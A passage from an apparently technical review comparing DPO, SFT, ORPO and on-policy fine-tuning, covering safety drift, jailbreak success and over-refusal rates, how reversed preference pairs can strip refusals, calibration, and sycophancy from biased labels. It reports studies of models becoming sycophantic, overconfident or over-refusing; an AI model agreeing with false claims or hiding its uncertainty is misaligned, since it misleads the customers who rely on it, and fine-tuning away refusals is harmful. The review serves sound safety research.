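At small and medium token budgets, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with SFT moved furthest towards the Dark Triad answers. DPO and inoculation prompting also produced clear increases, while ORPO and KL-regularised tuning produced no statistically significant change at any budget. The pattern was broadly similar in Qwen and Gemma models and on the other datasets, although legal reasoning caused less drift than mathematics.

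Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model while its preference term separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and that DPO drifts because it has no anchor. But the SFT term can't protect the persona by itself, because plain SFT has only that term and drifted the most. ORPO may have drifted less because the unsafe rejected answers helped, or because it learned less.

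Training on arithmetic may not make a model more Machiavellian, even if its questionnaire score rises. A finished assistant usually rejects Dark Triad statements with high confidence. If training makes it less decisive about questionnaire items in general, its probability of giving the trait's answer rises towards 50%, and this registers as a drift in character. A real change of persona would also have to show up in conversation, which these questionnaires don't test. They don't cover tone or self-description either, which matter more to a shop.

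Most objectives left scores largely stable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and on tests of toxicity and gender bias. So task training didn't make the models broadly less truthful, although TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### The same UltraFeedback prompts under both methods

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, avoided some of these problems. They mainly compared four parameter-efficient methods, which train a small number of added weights, but their design also separates SFT from DPO. For each method they trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B assistants on the same number of UltraFeedback prompts, for five passes, at two learning rates. An AI judge had scored the rejected answers lower than the chosen ones, much as a judge might score a deployer's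 pairs, and no one had selected them for being unsafe.

Every model replied to 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, and a safety classifier scored the replies. The original Llama assistant gave safe replies to 94% of the instructions, Qwen to 84% and Mistral to 55%. The median change in the share of safe replies differed between DPO and SFT by less than one percentage point, or about three instructions, and the mean change differed by less than two points. DPO did better than SFT in only two of the eleven categories.

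Other choices, such as which parameters to train, affected safety more than the choice between DPO and SFT. LoRA and a similar adapter method generally preserved safety or slightly improved it. Two methods that train artificial prompt tokens reduced it more often, especially in Mistral. On a separate test of social bias, DPO did slightly less harm than SFT.

Safety changes also varied much less after DPO than after SFT, with standard deviations of 3.45 and 9.85 points respectively. A deployer who runs a single SFT job is therefore more likely to see a large change in either direction, even though the typical change is about the same for both methods. DPO may vary less because each pair's weight shrinks during training, which limits the effect of extra passes over the data.

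Some of DPO's stability comes from leaving out failed runs. Six of the 36 DPO models trained at the higher learning rate, 0.001, produced invalid probabilities, and Taraghi and colleagues excluded them, along with four SFT models that failed in the same way. They also excluded 19 models that could no longer hold a sensible conversation. The exclusions make sense because no deployer would knowingly release such a model, but DPO looks stable only among the runs that worked.

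The comparison uses at most 24 matched configurations, too few to rule out a modest difference. Still, it is the closest of these studies to what a deployer does, because it trains finished assistants on general preference data. It also shows milder effects than the OLMo experiment that used pairs from the same dataset.

### Training refusals into a model

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared SFT and ORPO as ways to make a model refuse. They trained all the weights of pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants. They then tested the results on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, on StrongREJECT, and on harmless requests from XSTest.

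| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Every model was less vulnerable and over-refused less after ORPO than after SFT. The objective can't be credited with all of this difference, because the training data also differed, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. SFT trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO trained on 11,179 prompts, all from BeaverTails, so it had nearly three times as much safety data and no harmless prompts to dilute it.

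That difference could easily account for much of the drop in attack success. It explains the lower over-refusal less well, because training on safety data would normally make a model decline more harmless requests, as the loosest threshold in POROver did. The measurement may be partly responsible, since Nguyen and colleagues detected over-refusal by stock phrases, which can miss refusals that are worded differently.

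The models also seem to have lost some knowledge with ORPO. On 200 multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT, and the gap for Gemma was similar.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) matched the data more closely in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They started from an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that could already follow instructions, and built about 35,000 preference pairs in six languages, about 15% of which dealt with harmful requests. SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO used the full pairs and started from either the original model or the SFT model. GPT-4 and paid native speakers judged whether the replies to harmful prompts were harmful. The last column gives the share of ordinary prompts on which the trained model's reply beat the original model's.

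| Training | Harmful replies, GPT-4 as judge | Harmful replies, human judges | Win rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.7% | – |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO from the original model | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

Starting from the same model and using the same pairs, SFT removed more than twice as many harmful replies as DPO, based on GPT-4's ratings. Human judges found much more harm overall but ranked the methods the same way. Applying DPO after SFT raised the win rate by about four points but lost a little of the safety gain. Aakanksha and colleagues prefer this combination because it balances the two aims. A deployer concerned mainly with refusals might well stop after SFT.

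The content of the pairs may explain why DPO was weaker here. Two capable models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 picked the better one. Many pairs about harmful requests probably contained two acceptable answers, and the SORRY-Bench experiment showed that DPO can work very poorly with such pairs.

But changing the safety pairs was enough to reverse the ranking of the methods within this study. When the pairs covered only harms specific to a culture, such as slurs against a local minority, SFT followed by DPO did better than SFT alone. It gave harmful replies to 7.6% of prompts about local harms, compared with 10.9% for SFT alone, and to 8.0% of prompts about widely recognised harms, compared with 11.0%.

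### Whether stronger training works in both directions

If a preference method can install refusals more strongly than SFT, it might also remove them more strongly when the labels are reversed. Mathematically, DPO should do this, at least at first. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the direction of the gradient, and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 either way. The effect on other prompts changes sign too. The first step on pairs where the refusal is the rejected answer therefore weakens refusals by as much as the same step would have strengthened them with the labels swapped.

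SFT doesn't have this symmetry. Suppose an assistant begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" the other 5%. A step of SFT on "Sure" raises that token's raw score by 0.95 units and lowers that of "Sorry" by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by 1.9 units. A step on "Sorry" widens the gap by only 0.1 units, because the model already gives that answer nearly every time. Training on the compliant answer therefore changes the gap 19 times as much as training on the refusal.

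SFT may therefore look weak when researchers use it to reinforce refusals and still be quite capable of removing them. For this reason, we can't use Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of ORPO and SFT to predict which would do more damage. ORPO would have the same asymmetry because it contains the whole SFT loss.

The experiments suggest that the contrast within the preference pairs matters more than whether training uses DPO or SFT. DPO on the harmless-looking pairs that Yoon and colleagues designed to break refusals did more damage than comparable SFT. When the pairs had little to do with refusing, DPO improved safety less than SFT in the main multilingual experiment, and on UltraFeedback it changed the safety of finished assistants about as much as SFT did.

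The pattern is only a reasonable guess because these results come from different models, tests and learning rates. A proper test would train one assistant on one set of pairs using both DPO and SFT, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and compare the resulting models at equal gains on the intended task. Until then, a shop has more reason to worry about DPO if its rejected answers include refusals than if its pairs differ only in how they describe a product.

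### Negative examples and on-policy answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether negative examples or on-policy answers affect how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions with four methods: SFT, SimPO, and two on-policy methods, only one of which learned from wrong answers. SimPO, the only offline preference method, used wrong answers from another model as its rejected answers. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT for the same gain in chemistry, while both on-policy methods caused much less. Forgetting in this experiment therefore depended far more on whether the answers were on-policy than on whether the method used negative examples. But SimPO has no reference model, so the result may not apply exactly to DPO. The researchers also measured forgetting on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and truthfulness,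 but not refusals, and wrong chemistry answers are very different negative examples from polite refusals.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen assistants on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, using either SFT on answers from a larger model or GRPO, the on-policy method from the OLMo arithmetic runs. They tested for forgetting on other tasks, including two safety datasets. After SFT on the general-knowledge task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the other tasks fell by an average of 38.5 points. After GRPO it didn't fall, and the model learned the general-knowledge task slightly better than with SFT. These averages combine safety with mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how many refusals each method removed.

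Removing GRPO's penalty on distance from the original model made little difference in most of the runs. This fits the limited protection that beta gives in DPO, and suggests that on-policy training preserves old abilities mainly because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. A deployer may be able to get part of this benefit without reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass and ran SFT on the correct ones, it forgot little or nothing. SFT on answers that the original model had written once, before training, was much less protective.

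They didn't test DPO, and on-policy training doesn't always protect refusals, as the OLMo arithmetic runs and the PPO run on TÜLU 2 showed.

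## Confidence and calibration after DPO

The tests of forgetting counted right and wrong answers but didn't measure whether a model is still less confident when it is wrong. This matters to a deployer because a wrong delivery date does less harm if the assistant signals doubt and the shop can pass the question to a person.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, that is the probability of the letter it picks. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers often ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives an answer with the same meaning.

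In a self-check, researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Stated confidence is the confidence the model expresses in its written output, such as "I'm 80% sure".

These measures can disagree. The shop's assistant might give "Friday" a probability of 95%, give "Yes" 70% in a self-check, and tell the customer it is 90% sure, which is the only figure the customer sees.

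Each measure has known weaknesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so self-checks could overstate confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), a 2023 study found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, but a later study found it prone to overconfidence.

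### ECE and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the shop's assistant predicts ten delivery dates. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

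AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The assistant's six right and four wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower confidence in 2, and the same confidence in 10. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

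If the assistant instead reported 60% confidence in all ten dates, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, and the shop couldn't tell which dates to check. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to report confidence before and after reasoning, notes that a method can improve one of these measures while making the other worse.

ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so if training fixes some of its errors, its ECE falls even though its confidence stays at 100%.

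### How often an answer occurs and which answer wins

Suppose a training set contains 100 questions that the model can't tell apart, and the right answer is "Yes" to 70 of them and "No" to 30. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of $p$, its average SFT loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest, at 0.61, when $p$ is 0.7, and rises to 0.76 when $p$ is 0.9. SFT therefore pushes the model's probability for each answer towards how often that answer occurs in the data. If the data are representative, that is also how often the answer is right.

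Now suppose DPO trains on the same questions, with the right answer as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. "Yes" wins 70% of the pairs, so by the same reasoning as in the warranty example, the best margin is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. If the model started with probability $p_0$ on "Yes", and $q$ is the share of pairs that "Yes" wins, the best final probability satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

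At beta 0.1, the log-probability gap between the two answers has to widen by 8.5 nats to reach the optimum. A model that began undecided would then be 99.98% confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time, and it would be calibrated only if beta were 1. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, but it still pushes the model toward overconfidence.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that training with the type of loss used in SFT should leave little miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence there would reduce its loss, and training should find such easy improvements. The argument covers only questions like those in the training data, and only cases in which the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. A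 model often can't do this when it has to work through a long calculation first.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The DPO model had also received an extra round of training on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but it doesn't rule it out.

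For a deployer, the case for SFT is weakest in assuming that the data are representative. Suppose 70 of 100 parcels arrive by Friday, but the shop's style guide requires confident replies, so all 100 example answers say the parcel will arrive by Friday. SFT then pushes the model towards promising Friday every time, because the model learns how often an answer appears in the training data, regardless of how often it is true.

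Ordinary SFT doesn't reliably improve confidence scores even on standard datasets. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, using 12 confidence measures. SFT made the scores worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The study measured how well confidence ranks answers by quality, which is closer to AUROC than to ECE. By contrast, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that SFT improved calibration, even on unfamiliar data, when the model learned to output a single decision token. That task is much closer to the yes-or-no example than a customer chat is.

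### Training Qwen3-4B with both methods

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran SFT and DPO on the same data, starting each from the same finished assistant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also ran GRPO, the on-policy method from the OLMo arithmetic experiment. The 35,000 training examples came from public datasets of reading questions, news classification, common-sense reasoning, school mathematics and trivia. For mathematics and trivia, SFT trained on correct answers that the model had written itself.

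The researchers used each SFT example answer as the chosen answer for DPO. The rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string. Beta was 0.05. They tested the models on seven tasks from the same datasets, using answer probability for the four classification tasks and self-checks for the mathematics task and the two trivia tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
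|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

SFT greatly improved both ECE and AUROC. DPO improved ECE but slightly lowered AUROC, so the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on average.

Xie and colleagues attribute the better ECE after DPO to higher accuracy. That fits the four classification tasks, where accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 points and ECE fell by 4.5, but not trivia without supporting documents, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 although accuracy dropped by about a point. For that trivia task, the next table sorts each model's answers into tenths, from least to most confident, and gives the middle tenths.

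| Tenth of trivia answers | Before training: right / confidence | SFT: right / confidence | DPO: right / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 24% / 23% | 15% / 23% | 18% / 0% |
| Fourth | 34% / 98% | 23% / 31% | 27% / 0% |
| Fifth | 45% / 100% | 44% / 46% | 42% / 29% |
| Sixth | 59% / 100% | 64% / 64% | 62% / 100% |
| Seventh | 74% / 100% | 81% / 78% | 88% / 100% |

After SFT, confidence rises gradually with accuracy. After DPO, it still jumps from near 0% to 100%, as it did before training, but the jump now comes where about half the answers are right, a sensible place for it, instead of about a third. The DPO formula predicts this pattern. At beta 0.05, it multiplies the evidence by 20, which pushes confidence to near 100% on anything the model gets right clearly more than half the time and to near zero on anything below half.

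Nearly all of the fall in average AUROC comes from mathematics, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81, although AUROC fell by 0.056 on reading questions and rose by 0.041 on common-sense sentence completion.

The training data help to explain why SFT did so well. They included self-checking examples, which mixed the model's right and wrong answers and trained it to judge them, the same skill that the self-checks measured. However, DPO used the same examples, with the correct verdict chosen and the wrong one rejected, and gained much less, so the data alone don't explain the difference between the methods. Some of it may come from the amount of training. Both methods ran for 1,600 steps, but SFT used 32 examples per step and DPO used 16 pairs, so DPO trained on half as many prompts, at half the learning rate.

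Confidence that varies gradually is useful to a deployer who wants to handle doubtful answers differently. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31% before SFT, but from 1.6% to 83.5% after SFT. They didn't repeat this test with the DPO model, but its confidence is about as polarised as the original model's. A shop that used the DPO model and passed doubtful questions to its staff would therefore probably find that moving the threshold makes little difference.

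*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a smaller difference in favour of DPO, with an average ECE of 0.101 after DPO and 0.112 after SFT. The confidence scores came partly from a separate verifier and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the model's own confidence.

### Fewer errors flagged after DPO

Nikazad and Ramanujan's *Forward versus Backward* (2026) provides a parallel to the loss of AUROC in mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on GSM8K, the same school mathematics problems. One version learned to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and another learned to prefer correct verdicts on a proposed answer over incorrect ones. At test time, each model solved a problem and then checked its own answer, marking it as a pass or a fail.

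Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its own errors. The version trained on solutions flagged 44.7%, and the version trained on verdicts flagged 46.3%. Nikazad and Ramanujan had expected the opposite and suggest that preference optimization makes a model more confident in its own output.

These percentages are based on few errors. The tests used 350 problems for the original and solution-trained models, and 250 for the verdict-trained model. Combining these totals with the reported accuracies gives the following counts.

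| Model | Accuracy | Errors flagged | Right answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.1% | 40 of 59 | 39 of 291 |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 21 of 47 | 31 of 303 |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 19 of 41 | 9 of 209 |

For the solution-trained model, a rough 95% interval for the fall is 5 to 42 percentage points. Some of the fall could have occurred because training fixed the errors that were easiest to spot. But even if the original model had flagged all 12 of the errors that disappeared, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47.

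Both trained models also flagged fewer right answers, so they had become more lenient in general. Leniency may fully explain the change in the verdict-trained model, since 19 of the 28 answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 40 of 79 for the original model. Only 21 of the 52 answers the solution-trained model flagged were wrong, so its checking seems to have become less accurate as well as more lenient.

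The study has no SFT arm. SFT on the same correct solutions might have reduced flagging just as much, since it would also train the model only to produce solutions. Xie's SFT model improved at checking mathematics, with its AUROC rising to 0.897, but its training included self-checks.

### Calibrated DPO

A model's stated confidence can also change during preference training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Tulu 2 7B's ratings varied widely before DPO and were mostly high afterwards.

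They then proposed calibrated DPO (CDPO), which adds pairs that differ only in the rating. The researchers attach a random high rating (7 to 10) and a random low one (0 to 3) to both answers in an ordinary preference pair. The model learns to prefer the high rating on the chosen answer and the low rating on the rejected answer. With $r(y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$ for an answer's scaled gain in log probability, the loss for one pair is

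$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big) - w\,\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, and $w$ sets the weight of the terms for the ratings.

Leng and colleagues tested CDPO on a Mistral-7B model that had already been trained with DPO. To separate the effect of the new loss from that of more data, they also continued ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets, where the model reasoned step by step before answering.

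| Training | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.342 | 0.570 | 61.8% |
| DPO | 0.329 | 0.564 | 63.9% |
| More DPO on the extra pairs | 0.241 | 0.609 | 65.8% |
| CDPO on the extra pairs | 0.184 | 0.657 | 65.3% |

Ordinary DPO hardly changed the calibration of this model's ratings, which was already poor after SFT. So the shift towards high ratings in Tulu 2 doesn't mean that DPO always raises the ECE of stated confidence. CDPO roughly halved the ECE with little loss of accuracy, but continuing ordinary DPO alone produced more than half of that improvement.

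CDPO doesn't use correctness labels. It assumes the chosen answer deserves more confidence, which is reasonable if people chose it for being right. But if a shop's preference pairs are meant to teach a cheerful brand voice, both answers may contain the same facts. CDPO would then train the assistant to assign high confidence to a cheerful reply and low confidence to a plain one.

The similarly named *Cal-DPO* (2024) adjusts the rewards implied by the DPO loss and doesn't try to match a model's confidence to its accuracy.

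### Restoring calibration after preference training

The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on questions with known answers. A number above one makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that a temperature fitted on one subject often doesn't suit another. A shop that fits it on delivery questions may still get inflated confidence on warranty questions. Their method, CALM, adjusts the model's weights during further training, rewarding less concentrated predictions on held-out questions while keeping the model accurate on the training set.

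A short round of SFT after DPO can improve calibration more than temperature scaling does. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced ECE from 0.195 to 0.024, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.113. Accuracy rose slightly, and an AI judge still rated the model's ordinary replies about as highly as before.

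On a dataset left out of the training, the same model's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069, no better than with temperature scaling. For OLMo 2 7B, however, SFT reduced ECE on that dataset from 0.133 to 0.023, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.116. When Xiao and colleagues trained the models on the text of the questions as well, accuracy on the familiar datasets rose by 17 to 23 points, but ECE was higher than after the simpler SFT. All these figures are based on the probabilities of answer letters, so they don't establish that the model will express appropriate doubt in a conversation.

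A deployer without labelled questions can calibrate an assistant against its pretrained model, because pretrained models are often well calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found that when the two models agree on an answer, they process the question in much the same way, but the assistant is more confident. Their method fits a temperature that brings the assistant's confidence closer to the pretrained model's, with a separate correction for questions on which the two disagree. The method cut ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. Fitting requires the weights of both models, so the method can't be used with most hosted services.

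Other researchers have used DPO to improve calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) pairs answers that make the same factual claims with different levels of confidence, and marks the one whose confidence matches the facts as better. *LACIE* (2024) marks answers as better when they lead a simulated listener to accept correct claims and reject incorrect ones. This substantially improved calibration, as measured by the listener's judgements.

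On-policy training can include a similar incentive. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.09 on a question-answering dataset when trained with a reward for both calibration and correctness, and 0.38 when trained with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases. On unfamiliar datasets, the errors were 0.20 and 0.48, respectively.

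Each of these methods needs some way to tell which answers are right. A shop, for example, could check its old delivery promises against the dates the parcels arrived. It could then mark a cautious reply as better for the orders where the promise was wrong, and a confident one as better for the rest. Its ordinary preference pairs don't contain this information, because the person who picked the better reply usually didn't know when the parcel would arrive.

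## Preference for short, assured or agreeable answers

An employee who can't tell which of two replies about a delivery is true can still see how long each one is, how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with the customer. If employees base enough of their labels on these features, preference training can make an assistant less honest even though nobody labelled any answer for honesty.

### Hedges and plain statements

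The best-known evidence on hedges predates most current assistants. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the four preference datasets behind an open reward model for hedges and for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedges won about 9% less often than plain statements. The raters therefore preferred plain statements to hedges but had no special liking for expressions of certainty.

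The reward model had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how sure the replies sounded. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. Hedging about a capital city is rarely useful, though, so the bias may be weaker on harder questions.

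Models tend to hedge when they know less, so some hedged answers probably lost because they were worse. In the same paper's test of nine chat models on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. The human labels therefore don't prove that people dislike honesty. DPO can't separate a dislike of hedging from a dislike of worse answers, so it lowers the probability of the hedge in either case.

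In a general dataset, the resulting pressure against hedging is weak, because among a thousand pairs about 50 rejected answers and 45 chosen ones would contain a hedge. The pressure would be much stronger in a dataset like the outdoor shop's 400 pairs, where the chosen answer is nearly always the more confident one.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of the same models. The pretrained GPT-3 and its supervised fine-tuned version hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did the reverse. This suggests that preference training caused the difference, although that training used a reward model rather than DPO.

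People take an answer without a hedge to be confident. In an experiment with 25 participants, an assistant introduced its answers to trivia questions in different ways, and participants chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. So if an assistant is unsure of a delivery date but leaves out "I think", it sounds to most customers as if it has checked the date.

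The damage also lasted. In one version of the game, five of the assistant's first 20 answers were confidently wrong. Participants then made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, when the assistant's wording matched its accuracy. When the five early faults were needless hedges on correct answers, participants made the right decision in 98% of the later rounds.

### Agreement with the user

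Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model that used those features to predict which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthfulness.

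The study counted all agreement together, whether or not the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases by having an AI grader judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The last two columns show, for two kinds of claim, how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

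| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, shows almost no preference for agreement. Who votes and what instructions they receive may therefore matter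 a great deal.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels without training a model on them. They warn that if most users in the data are right, rewarding justified agreement could still teach a model to agree with users more generally. For example, a shop's customers are mostly right about what they ordered, so nearly every chosen answer in its data may begin by agreeing with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in the labels makes a model more sycophantic. They analysed the penalised reward objective from which DPO also starts. Take a prompt with a false claim, and let $p_0$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with it and $p$ the probability after ideal training. Then

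$$p - p_0 = p_0(1-p_0)\,\frac{w_{\text{agree}} - w_{\text{correct}}}{Z}$$

Here $w_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, $w_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all its answers. Agreement rises exactly when $w_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $w_{\text{correct}}$. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make it larger even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

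When beta is small, a slight bias in the preference data can substantially change a model's behavior. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer won 52.5% of the pairs in which the two differed, which implies a reward difference of 0.1 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the same preference applied to false claims and beta were 0.1, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward. In the other two datasets, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of such pairs, which would raise the rate to about 90%. Real training stops well short of these values, and other features of the answers also affect the reward.

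Because of the factor $p_0(1-p_0)$, the effect depends on the starting model's confidence. With the 52.5% preference, a model that agreed with the false claim only 1% of the time would then agree just 2.7% of the time. A finished assistant therefore shifts most on claims it was already unsure about. For a shop, these are probably details of its own products and policies, which the assistant never saw in pretraining. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and that the models' behaviour drifted in every setup they tried. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

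Deployers who use an AI judge to label their preference pairs can introduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid awkward corrections, even of factual errors, and the one for supportiveness penalised answers that challenge the user's position.

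They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, the on-policy method from earlier experiments, on rewards from these rubrics and from rubrics for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics, 36.9% with the opposite ones and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. A judge told to prefer "supportive" replies may well mislabel some pairs, but the experiment indicates that the effect is small.

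Adding a customer profile to the prompt had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, a matching one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. A shop that introduces profiles and a DPO-tuned model in the same week could easily attribute a rise in inappropriate agreement to the wrong change.

### How shorter answers lose their caveats

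A short answer can be honest, but an editor who wants shorter replies will usually cut the sentences that don't directly answer the question, and those are often the caveats.

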